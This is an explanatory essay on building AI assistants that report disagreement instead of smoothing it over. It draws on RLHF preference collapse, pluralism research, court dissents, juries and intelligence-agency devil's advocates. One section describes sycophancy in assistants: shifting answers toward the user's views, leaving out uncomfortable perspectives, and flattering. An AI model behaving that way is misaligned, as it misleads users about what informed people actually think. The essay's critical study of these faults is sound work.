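# Building AI assistants that surface disagreement rather than smoothing it over

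## What it means for an assistant to smooth over disagreement

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of the questions people bring to assistants are contested, meaning that informed people disagree because the evidence is unsettled, because their values differ, or both. An assistant can report such a disagreement or smooth it over, which means giving one blended or majority answer that hides a disagreement the reader would want to know about.

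Consider whether a city should expand its car-free streets, a question that Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use as an illustration. Here is one invented answer:

> Car-free streets can make a city safer and more pleasant. A balanced approach works best, which means expanding them gradually, allowing sensible exemptions, and consulting residents along the way.

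And here is another:

> People disagree about this, partly over facts and partly over priorities. Those who want a broad expansion put safety and clean air first. Some disabled residents and delivery firms accept expansion only with exemptions, because they need a vehicle at the door. Others want to keep the present access because they expect traffic to move to the next street. Studies of earlier schemes could narrow the dispute about traffic, but they wouldn't settle how to weigh a quieter street against a longer trip for somebody else.

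The first answer contains nothing false, but it presents one of three positions, expansion with exemptions, as the one sensible people reach, so the reader cannot tell that anyone objects. The second answer could still recommend a position, since an assistant can report a disagreement and also give a verdict. Not every question should be answered the second way. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, laying out two camps would be false balance, which means presenting a settled question or a marginal view as though opinion were evenly divided.

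### How training on preferences yields one answer

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes for statisticians the stages in which developers build an assistant. The model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers written by people, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Next, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and hired raters mark the one they prefer, which is easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, called its reward. In the last stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

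Companies now combine it with other methods, but they still use the comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning.

What happens when the raters disagree? The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, turns two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

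$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Each answer gets one reward, $r_A$ or $r_B$, no matter who is rating. A hundred people who all waver between two answers can therefore produce the same pair of rewards as a hundred people split into two firm camps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) states the underlying assumption that when raters disagree, aggregating their choices recovers the true signal. This is a fair assumption when raters disagree about what a blurry photograph shows, but when they disagree about car-free streets, there may be no single signal to recover.

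Suppose 100 raters compare answer A, "expand broadly", with answer B, "keep the present access", and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. The formula fits that split when $r_A - r_B = \ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. If the assistant gives answer A with probability $p$, its average reward is $r_B + 0.41p$, which is largest when $p = 1$, so the assistant learns to give A every time. The 40 raters affect only the size of the gap between the rewards. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a split of 51 to 49 and calls the result preference collapse.

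Developers do not in practice maximize reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before this stage, and the best the assistant can then do is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{start}}(A)}{P_{\text{start}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the odds come to 1.5 and the 60/40 split survives. That is a lucky case. Lower $\beta$ to 0.1 and A takes about 98% of the answers. Keep $\beta$ at 1 but start from a model that already gives A nine times in ten, and A takes 93%. Xiao and colleagues checked two small models and found that the starting probabilities for a random pair of answers usually lay close to 0 or 1, so an even start is rare.

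Even in the lucky case, where sixty users in a hundred would read A and forty would read B, someone who asks only once would not learn that the other answer has supporters.

However, preference training rewards whole answers, and an answer C might report both positions. If C is among the candidates and the raters like it best, the assistant learns to give C. Whether training smooths over a disagreement therefore depends on which answers the raters see and which they prefer, as well as on the averaging.

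### Three things "pluralism" can mean

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims that people tend to conflate when they ask for a model that respects disagreement. Under Overton pluralism, one answer presents the whole range of reasonable views on a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public will accept for discussion at a given time.) Under steerable pluralism, a model answers faithfully from a perspective it is told to take. Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's.

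Wu and Bodhwani show how the three diverge on the street question. They imagine a population in which 50% would expand broadly, 30% would expand with exemptions and 20% would keep the current access. Take a model that always recommends expansion with exemptions, as the first invented answer does:

| Aim | What a tester checks | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Does one answer include all three positions? | It includes one of three |
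| Steerable | Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, does the model argue coherently from that priority? | The default answer cannot tell us; the tester has to give the instruction and look |
| Distributional | Over many runs, do the answers split 50/30/20? | They split 0/100/0, so 70 answers in every 100 would have to change |

A model could pass the third test perfectly by recommending broad expansion in half of its runs, exemptions in 30% and no change in the rest, but each reader would still see only one view. Overton pluralism is therefore the closest of the three aims to surfacing disagreement, and researchers have worked on it least. In a survey of literature up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and by the people whose views served as the standard. Only four of their 38 assignments fell under Overton pluralism.

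One reason may be that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They concede that a poorly chosen set of reasonable answers leads to false balance, and suggest that a model could state how much support each view has. This suggestion matters because readers can't tell from a bare list of positions who holds them or why.

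### Sycophancy is a separate fault

Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the user appears to believe or want. Researchers usually test for it by varying a signal about the user and checking whether the model's judgment changes. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes this as the standard test for "substantive" sycophancy. "Social" sycophancy, by contrast, is flattery and excessive validation, which can leave the judgment unchanged.

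A model can smooth over disagreement without being sycophantic. If it gives the same gradual-expansion answer to a cyclist, a van driver and someone who states no opinion, it would pass a test that varies only the user's opinion. A model can also be sycophantic when there is no informed disagreement to hide, as when it gives way to a user who insists that a correct sum is wrong.

The two faults overlap when an assistant omits views because of the user's opinion. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) treats a response as sycophantic if it leaves out alternative perspectives because raising them would be uncomfortable. Its taxonomy also includes a stranger case, hedging on a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people who are not in the conversation. Developers of assistants that report disagreement should watch for this, because a model crudely trained to show both sides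 will do it constantly.

### Does training remove views or pack them together?

The 60/40 case suggests that preference training removes views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argued in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent loss came from the trained model combining several views in one longer answer. They sampled five answers to each question from a small version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, before and after its training as a chat assistant. On 434 short controversial questions, the chat version's answers resembled one another about twice as closely as the base version's did (0.36 against 0.17 on a measure of shared words), but they were also eleven times as long. When GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", the base version mostly took a side, and the chat version had moved markedly toward "both". On a second set of 50 open-ended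 questions, the material that appeared only in the base version's answers tended to be unhelpful.

So some of the variety between answers had moved into the individual answers. This is a serious objection to inferring that a model suppresses views because its answers are alike. Training can evidently produce an answer like C.

The finding may not apply widely. The models are old, and the yes-or-no questions had only two sides to cover. A language model graded the answers, and its label "both" does not record whether an answer explained who holds each view. More recent results from Anthropic suggest that the behaviour varies from release to release. In its political test, Claude Opus 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8% of answers on Anthropic's consumer site, compared with 59.5% for the preceding Opus model.

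### What work since 2025 has added

An assistant can smooth over disagreement by blending the views or by giving only the majority's. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 model configurations to divide 100 points among the claimants in each of 42 ownership disputes, and the models did both. In one dispute, a couple share a tent that one of them bought. One group of people gave the buyer about 51 points and another gave all 100, while the models settled around 70, a blend that neither group had chosen. In another, a smith forges a sword from someone else's iron. The smaller group of people gave the smith 14 points and the larger group gave 70, and the models also gave 70. People formed distinct groups in 14 of the 42 disputes, and models in only 5. The models had to return bare numbers, so the experiment cannot show what they would have written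 if asked to explain the dispute.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries about everyday requests to a chatbot, and compares their choices with the output of 21 models. People differed widely on choices such as whether they would want words about faith or secular comfort when struggling with a loss. The models' English answers clustered at the secular and individualist end, where they matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of sets of four answers sampled from a model, none expressed traditional values, or none put security first. If raters never see the answer they would have preferred, no way of averaging their ratings can recover it.

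The reward model may also be least reliable where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended prompts. They found that reward models tracked the average rating less well on answers that split the raters.

Their more famous claim is that different models give strikingly similar answers. They drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models and scored similarity by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Average similarity within a model passed 0.8 on 79% of prompts, and average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the baseline for these scores was answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. When Schaeffer's group instead compared answers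 to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs already passed 0.8. The original pairs still passed that mark two to three times as often, but rewording the prompt raised the measured diversity, and nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these prompts would be. It therefore remains an open question whether the models' answers are unusually similar. Most of the prompts also asked for creative writing, where similar answers may be dull but don't hide a disagreement.

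The evidence on moral questions is also mixed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models showed high overall agreement but split on a set of cases, many of which moral philosophers already treat as contested. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared reasons instead of verdicts and found that the principles cited by leading models are more alike than those cited by human annotators. A developer who polls several models therefore cannot assume that their agreement reflects agreement among people, or that their reasons cover the reasons people would give.

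Training that pools judgments into one reward pushes a model toward a single answer, and human groups have long worked under a similar pressure. An appeals court must issue one ruling, an intelligence service must send its government an assessment it can act on, and the Catholic Church must decide whether to declare a person a saint. Members who disagree often have good reasons to keep quiet. All three institutions still made room for objections. Courts published them under the objector's name, intelligence services recorded them beside the main conclusion, and the Church appointed an official to raise them. Designers can copy these procedures and, in some cases, draw on evidence of what they achieved.

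## How courts record and protect dissent, and what it changes

Most appeals in the United States federal courts go to a panel of three judges, who hear the lawyers and then take a provisional vote in private. The senior judge in the majority assigns a judge on that side to draft the court's opinion, and the draft circulates among the panel. A judge who disagrees can write a dissent, which the other judges also see before publication. Epstein, Landes and Posner explain in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011) that the judge writing for the majority often then revises the opinion to meet the dissenter's objections, partly to blunt the criticism and partly to keep the third judge's vote. The court then publishes both texts, each under its author's name. The Supreme Court does much the same with nine justices.

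The majority therefore sees the objection while it can still revise its opinion or change its votes. According to a count cited by Epstein and colleagues, at least one justice switched sides between the first vote and publication in 36.6% of Supreme Court cases from 1969 to 1985, usually to join the majority rather than leave it. Justice White switched in 22.5% of the cases where he began in the minority, compared with 3.3% of those where he began in the majority.

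A federal judge can dissent safely because she holds office for life and nobody can cut her salary. She also writes the dissent herself, so her objection is recorded in her own words rather than in the majority's summary. In American courts, the majority's duty to reply comes from custom, not statute. If its opinion ignores a good objection, the majority looks as though it has no answer.

The custom of dissenting is fairly recent. Salamone (2014), in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion*, recounts how John Marshall, who became Chief Justice in 1801, replaced the justices' individual opinions with a single opinion for the Court. Dissent stayed unusual until 1941. The justices had life tenure throughout, so legal protection alone did not make dissent common.

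### Courts that keep their disagreements secret

The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg publishes one judgment with no vote count and no dissents, and its judges swear to keep their deliberations secret. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court published no dissents until a 1970 reform allowed them. Norway's Supreme Court began publishing dissents in 1863. It had resisted proposals in parliament to do so for more than four decades because it feared for its reputation. One in five of its decisions now carries a dissent, according to *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (2019).

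One argument for keeping dissent secret is that open disagreement weakens a court's authority. Learned Hand, an American appeals judge whom Salamone quotes, wrote in 1958 that disunity "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity". On this view, when people learn that even the best-qualified are unsure of the answer, they feel free to ignore the ruling if they think they can get away with it.

Another argument for keeping votes secret is that it protects judges' independence. EU judges in Luxembourg serve six-year terms that their home governments can decline to renew, so a government that could see how its judge voted could punish her for it. The German reform addressed this by giving constitutional judges a single twelve-year term. A designer who wants to attribute dissent to named people has to consider what those people could lose by being named.

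Secrecy also forces judges to keep revising the text until all of them can sign it. This may moderate the result, but may also produce passages vague enough for two camps to read differently, and an outsider cannot tell which passages those are.

Judges who are free to dissent sometimes choose unanimity instead. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional, the justices began deeply divided. Chief Justice Earl Warren feared that a split would encourage resistance, so he negotiated a unanimous opinion. According to a commentary on FindLaw, the unanimity was worth some loss of doctrinal clarity. In 2006 Chief Justice John Roberts made it his general policy to seek unanimity, and Sunstein quotes him as saying that the most successful chief justices help their colleagues "speak with one voice". In 1928 Charles Evans Hughes, who later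 became Chief Justice, granted that unanimity strengthens public confidence, but he thought it undesirable in a court of last resort if it was merely formal and recorded at the expense of strong conflicting views.

### How much disagreement stays hidden

A unanimous judgment from Luxembourg says nothing about whether the judges agreed. A unanimous judgment from an American court says more, but less than one might expect. Epstein and colleagues use the term "dissent aversion" for a judge's tendency to sign an opinion that she disagrees with, and they offer a simple model of how often disagreement surfaces:

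$$P(\text{at least one dissent}) = d\,[1 - p^n - (1-p)^n]$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges, $p$ is the chance that any one of them favours the party bringing the appeal, and the bracket is the chance that they do not all agree. The willingness to dissent, $d$, is treated here as the share of these splits that end in a published dissent.

Suppose $p$ is 0.7. Three judges will then split 63% of the time and nine judges 96% of the time, so the Supreme Court's larger size alone would make dissents about one and a half times as common there. The actual gap is far wider, with dissents in 62% of Supreme Court cases and just under 8% of published appeals decisions. Fitting the formula to those rates gives a $d$ of about 0.65 for the Supreme Court and 0.12 for the appeals panels, so roughly seven in eight splits on an appeals panel would leave no public trace. The exact figure depends on the guess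 about $p$, and appeals panels do hear easier cases, but even if $p$ for them is 0.9, $d$ rises only to 0.29.

A judge who disagrees may keep quiet because writing a dissent takes time and makes work for colleagues, who have to answer it and may resent it. Across the twelve regional appeals courts from 1990 to 2006, a 10% increase in cases per judge went with a fall of about 7% in the dissent rate, probably not because busier judges agree more. In a later study quoted in The New Republic's *Supreme Court Polarization*, the same three scholars said that Supreme Court decisions are unanimous when the ideological stakes are too small for a justice who disagrees to bother dissenting.

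The extra work for the majority shows in the length of its opinions. Epstein and colleagues studied 1,025 published appeals decisions from 1989 to 1991 and found that majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there was not, making them 41% longer. (Their paper's introduction gives the difference as about 20%.) Hard cases attract both long opinions and dissents, so they also controlled for caseload, subject and whether the court had reversed the decision under appeal. Majority opinions were still about 1,380 words longer when there was a dissent.

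Their Supreme Court figures come closer to showing that majorities act on a duty to answer dissents. In argued cases with a single dissent, majority opinions that mentioned the dissent were over 1,000 words longer than those in cases without one. When the majority did not mention the dissent, the increase was only 277 words, which could easily be chance. Majorities apparently use the extra words to reply, although the study did not assess the quality of the replies.

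### How often dissenters turn out to be right

The best-known dissents are those that later became law. In 1896 the Supreme Court upheld segregated railway carriages in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, over the lone dissent of Justice John Marshall Harlan, and 58 years later *Brown* rejected the reasoning he had attacked. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone was the only dissenter in 1940 when the Court let schools compel children to salute the flag, and the Court reversed itself in 1943. The FindLaw commentary cites *Plessy* as an example of how dissent helps the Court recognize its mistakes.

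The great majority of dissents are forgotten. In a sample of 206 Supreme Court cases with one dissenting opinion, Epstein and colleagues found that the Court never cited 175 of the dissents in a later case. The majority opinions in those cases drew 32 times as many citations as the dissents. On the appeals courts, later judges in the same circuit never cited 72 of 80 dissents. Few dissents can have become law, since the Supreme Court has overruled only a few hundred of its own decisions since 1789, and some of those had been unanimous.

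More immediately, an appeals-court dissent marks a decision as worth checking, and it can do this even if the dissenter is wrong. The Supreme Court agreed to hear 9.0% of the cases it was asked to review in which a lower-court judge had dissented, and 1.7% of those without a dissent. The comparison doesn't account for other reasons for taking a case, such as a conflict between two appeals courts, so the dissent may explain only part of the difference.

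Citation counts may also miss the objections that matter most. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a judge with a damaging objection will usually win a concession in private, because the majority would rather change its ruling than see the objection in print. On this view, published dissents mostly contain objections that failed to win a concession, and researchers have to look at how panels vote to find the effect of the successful ones.

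### What one judge of another party changes

The federal appeals courts assign judges to panels at random, which creates a natural experiment. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) examines 4,958 published decisions in politically contested areas such as sex discrimination, campaign finance and environmental regulation. It labels each of the 14,874 votes liberal or conservative and records whether a Republican or Democratic president appointed the judge.

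Panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result 34% of the time. With one Democratic appointee the figure was 39%, with two it was 50%, and with three it was 61%. Two judges can outvote a third, so it is surprising that the odd one out matters at all. However, some of this gradient would appear even if no judge influenced another, because the third judge supplies the deciding vote whenever the other two split. The votes of individual judges are better evidence. In the areas where party predicted votes, judges cast liberal votes at these rates:

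| Judge's appointing party | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democratic | 45% | 51% | 63% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees votes almost exactly like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican ones. Across the sample, a judge's colleagues mattered as much to her votes as her own party did.

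The pattern has exceptions. In criminal appeals, property-rights cases and challenges to the reach of federal power, neither a judge's party nor her colleagues' party made much difference to her vote. On abortion and the death penalty, a judge's party predicted her vote, but her colleagues did not shift it. Sunstein and his coauthors infer that judges vote their convictions on these two issues. If that is right, a colleague who disagrees has the least effect in disputes about deeply held values.

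These figures show that mixed panels decide differently, but not that they decide better. Cross and Tiller, in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), tried to measure something closer to quality. They studied decisions by the appeals court in Washington, D.C., from 1991 to 1995 that invoked the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. (The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024.) The revealing cases were those where the doctrine favoured an outcome that the panel's majority would dislike politically. Panels drawn from one party followed the doctrine in 7 of 21 such cases (33%), while panels with one member from the other party followed it in 47 of 76 (62%).

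The difference is large, but it comes from a small number of cases. The measure is also rough, because it counts every refusal to accept the agency's reading as disobedience, even though some agencies must have misread their statutes. When the doctrine suited the majority, mixed and one-party panels did not differ significantly. This is what we would expect if the lone judge's role is to stop the majority from bending a rule.

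Cross and Tiller compare this judge to a whistleblower. They doubt that the majority mainly fears reversal, because the Supreme Court reviews very few cases and its conservative majority at the time posed little threat to Republican appointees. They think it more likely that the third judge makes the other two notice a shortcut they had taken without realizing it. Epstein and colleagues prefer an explanation based on strength of feeling. A judge who cares a great deal about a case will take the trouble to dissent, and a colleague who cares less gives way to avoid the quarrel. Linkous and Tiller later defended the whistleblower account in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* against the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who rejects it.

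Which account is right matters to anyone hoping to copy the effect. If the third judge influences the others by pointing out errors, someone assigned to look for errors might do as well. If she influences them because she cares enough to make trouble, she has to believe the view she argues for. The court data cannot separate the two accounts, because every judge was voting her own view. Laboratory experiments on assigned objectors can, and they are best discussed with the history of the devil's advocate.

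### Whether people accept a divided ruling

Learned Hand worried that visible disagreement weakens a court's authority. Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009) tested this by having people read mock newspaper articles that described Supreme Court decisions as either unanimous or decided by the narrowest majority. Unanimous rulings drew more support, even from people who disliked the outcome, on both prominent and obscure issues.

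Salamone got more complicated results. In one experiment, reported by The New York Times, he described a real decision that let a city take private homes for commercial development. He told one group the true vote of 5 to 4, another that the decision was unanimous, a third that there was a single dissent, and a fourth nothing about the vote. About the same share of each group disagreed with the decision. He then tried three invented rulings. The vote made no difference to opinions on same-sex marriage, the most prominent issue. On an obscure question about resolving contract disputes, opponents of the ruling accepted it more readily when the majority was large. On a question of workplace privacy, which was between the other two in prominence, opponents accepted the ruling more readily when the Court was divided. Salamone's explanation is that a dissent assures the losers that somebody argued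 their side.

*Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* tested this in Norway with 1,085 people from a nationally representative panel. They read about three fictitious rulings. A random third were told that the court was unanimous, a third that it had split three to two, and a third nothing about the vote. For a ruling on whether the children of deported immigrants could stay in the country, learning of a split raised acceptance by 9% compared with learning nothing about the vote. Supporters and opponents of the ruling responded alike, so reassurance for the losers cannot fully explain the effect. For the other two rulings, a split raised acceptance by about 4%, which could be due to chance, and it did not lower acceptance of any ruling.

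In the Norwegian study, news of a unanimous vote also raised acceptance of the asylum ruling, by 5%. The analysis compared news of each kind of vote with no news of the vote, but did not compare the two kinds with each other, so it does not show that a split court persuades people better than a united one. Both effects are small compared with the differences between people with opposing prior opinions. Among those who heard nothing about the vote, opponents of the asylum ruling were 53% less accepting than supporters.

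Whether unanimous rulings promote legitimacy is still an open question. *No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026), whose subtitle mentions "the limits of consensus", reports three further experiments on it. The Norwegian experiment has a more basic limitation for assistant design, because its participants learned that two judges disagreed but never read why. The finding suggests that people can hear of a split without losing faith in the institution, but it leaves open whether the dissenters' reasons would have helped them think about the case.

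### Juries and the power to block

A juror who disagrees can withhold her vote but cannot publish an opinion. Whether the other jurors need her vote depends on the decision rule. *Inside the Jury* (Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, 1983) tested three rules on 69 twelve-person mock juries recruited from Massachusetts jury pools. Every jury watched the same filmed re-enactment of a murder trial. Some had to reach a unanimous verdict, some needed ten votes and some needed eight.

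The unanimous juries deliberated nearly twice as long as those that needed only eight votes. Juries that could outvote a minority tended to vote early and then argue for verdicts, whereas unanimous juries spent more time going through the evidence before they took sides. When eight votes were enough, people in small factions spoke less, and discussion usually stopped soon after the eighth vote. Unanimous juries kept talking past that point, and used the extra time to correct mistakes about the evidence and ask the judge to clarify the law. Verdicts differed less than the discussions did. Because the study used a single case and nobody's liberty was at stake, it is better evidence about how people talk under each rule than about how often real juries err.

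In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court required state juries to be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. A Louisiana jury had convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by a vote of ten to two, when only Louisiana and Oregon still allowed convictions without unanimity. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion described how Louisiana had adopted its rule in 1898 to make Black jurors' votes count for less. The Court relied on the historical meaning of "trial by an impartial jury", and Gorsuch declined to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of unanimity. The decision also rejected the outcome of a 1972 Oregon case, vindicating the four justices who had dissented in it 48 years earlier.

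A holdout on a jury that must be unanimous has more power than a dissenting judge, because the majority cannot reach a verdict without her. But Epstein and colleagues note that the other jurors can declare themselves deadlocked and leave the case to a new jury, which is unlikely to include another holdout. She also faces more pressure than a dissenting judge, and if she gives in, the verdict looks the same as one that every juror believed from the start. Courts that publish dissents let the majority win but give the public a record of the objection, whereas a unanimous jury has to deal with the objection but leaves no record of it.

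### When unanimity is a warning

In the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 17a), Rav Kahana says that if all the judges in a capital case vote to convict, the court acquits. The Talmud explains that a court had to wait overnight before convicting so that the judges could look for grounds to acquit, and if every judge already favoured conviction, nobody would be left to look.

Gunn and colleagues (2016), in *Too Good to Be True*, cite the rule and supply a justification from probability. Their main example is a police line-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. A witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect half the time and an innocent one a tenth of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is faulty, perhaps because only the suspect has the right colour of hair, and then every witness picks him whether he is guilty or not. If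 $n$ witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability that he is guilty is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5^n + 0.01}{(0.99 \times 0.5^n + 0.01) + (0.99 \times 0.1^n + 0.01)}$$

One identification raises the probability of guilt to 82%, and two raise it to 93%. Further unanimous identifications lower it, to 80% with five witnesses and 52% with ten, which is hardly higher than before anyone had looked. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick even a guilty man only about once in a thousand times, while one line-up in a hundred is faulty, so ten identical answers are much better evidence of a faulty line-up than of guilt.

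The fall in the probability of guilt depends on the task being hard. If a witness at a fair line-up recognized a guilty man 99 times in 100, ten unanimous witnesses would leave that probability at about 99%, because we would expect honest witnesses to agree. Likewise, ten doctors agreeing that smoking causes cancer is no reason for suspicion. Agreement among ten answers is more suspicious when the question usually divides informed people, especially if the answers share a possible source of error, as ten runs of one language model do.

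## How intelligence agencies build in dissent, and how it has performed

The American intelligence agencies give their joint view of a major question, such as whether a foreign state is building nuclear weapons, in a National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, organizes the drafting, and agency representatives argue over the text. An agency that cannot accept a judgment may record its own view, under its name, in a footnote or box. The dissent is sincere, as in a court, but it comes from a whole organization, so no single analyst has to dissent alone.

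The best-known case is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it was buying aluminium tubes that they believed were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence was not compelling, and it called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department, which had centrifuge experts in its laboratories, thought the tubes were probably for something else but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

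After the invasion of 2003, American inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme and had wanted the aluminium tubes for artillery rockets. The State Department had been right to doubt the estimate's main judgment. The Energy Department had been right about the tubes but had still agreed that Iraq was restarting the programme. Neither department dissented from the estimate's other large error, the claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and a right to dissent does not help when nobody has an objection to raise.

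The objections that did get into the estimate had little effect on its readers. White House officials said in July 2003 that President George W. Bush and his national security adviser had not read the whole document, including the annex containing State's doubts about the uranium. Bush had used the uranium claim in a speech to Congress that January. The unclassified version that the agencies released in October 2002 smoothed over the disagreement. It mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, without saying who they were, and left out State's broader objection.

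### The American attempt to appoint a critic

A dissenting footnote gets written only if someone already disagrees. In their bulletin for 6 October 1973, CIA analysts wrote that neither Israel nor its Arab neighbours seemed intent on starting a war. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that day. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month earlier, accepted that analysts had the evidence but misinterpreted it. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the agencies needed an "automatic challenge" to their consensus.

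Colby's staff first tried the idea out in January 1974, when General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, had an officer play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham then suggested adding an annex with an artificial dissent, clearly labelled as such, to estimates that had passed unanimously year after year.

The staff then interviewed current and former heads of the analytical offices. Most opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some argued that the role drives whoever plays it toward extreme positions, partly because everybody knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an objection that the agencies had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for estimates, thought it would confuse policymakers. Many wanted analysts to challenge one another during drafting instead. The staff also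 noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions of the scheme least likely to have any effect.

Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, thought the critic should mainly help analysts rather than present dissent to policymakers. He wanted an outsider who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the daily intelligence, and who could point out what they had overlooked or suppressed. This might avoid confusion, but policymakers would get a better judgment without seeing the disagreement behind it.

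In February 1975 Carver set out his objections in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they are "invariably wrong", and that a standing critic implies a lack of confidence in the analysts. He had a point, because readers cannot tell a serious objection from a routine one if a critic objects to everything. But he agreed that the agencies should take particular care when they were almost unanimous or when a mistake could be disastrous.

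General Samuel Wilson, who had succeeded Graham, sent Colby a compromise that month. The officer in charge of each estimate would make sure that it represented minority views, and would report the main disputes to Colby or the agencies' joint board. Carver's office would normally appoint a devil's advocate only if a paper met one of three conditions:

- It was unusually significant for American interests and policy.
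- It contained clearly controversial judgments.
- It made estimates that would probably have serious adverse effects on American policy if they were wrong.

The critic would be a senior officer who argued the opposing case throughout the paper's preparation and sought out other people's doubts. There is no known record of Colby acting on the proposal.

Wilson's conditions are still a sensible answer to Carver, since they reserve the critic for papers where an objection is worth the effort. The condition about controversy is the least useful, because a controversial judgment usually has sincere opponents already. A devil's advocate can add more to a judgment like that of October 1973, when the agencies broadly agreed and a mistake had serious consequences.

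### Why Team B has a bad name

In 1976 the agencies tried competing analyses instead. An outside board that advised the president had asked for a rival analysis of Soviet strategic weapons because critics of détente thought the official estimates were too mild. Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. In each of three exercises, a "Team A" of government analysts and a "Team B" chosen by Bush and a committee of the board worked on the same question.

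The teams on missile accuracy and air defence cooperated and attracted no publicity. The third Team B, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined the much broader subject of Soviet objectives and wrote a long polemic against the official analysts. Somebody soon leaked it, and opponents of détente used it in their campaign. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who developed many of the agency's analytical methods, later said the name made him think of "entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries".

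Two of the three exercises had gone well, so the experiment did not discredit competition as such. The Pipes exercise posed a question too broad for evidence to settle, and the team's sponsors already believed the official view was wrong in a particular direction. A presidential commission that investigated the Iraq failure drew a similar lesson in 2005. It wanted contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome", but insisted that they not merely take a harder line, as Team B had.

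### Permanent critics, and the warnings of September 2023

Israel's military intelligence had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and afterwards it set up a small unit to dispute its own analysts' conclusions. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers can send papers directly to the head of military intelligence and to other senior decision-makers.

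The CIA created its Red Cell within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Red Cell writes to provoke thought and does not speak for the agency. In two declassified papers from March 2003, it considered what might happen if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. The Defense Intelligence Agency also appointed a devil's advocate after the attacks, and Dutch military intelligence had one from 2008 for quality control. The Red Cell had existed for a year when the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons, so having a unit like this is evidently not enough to prevent such mistakes.

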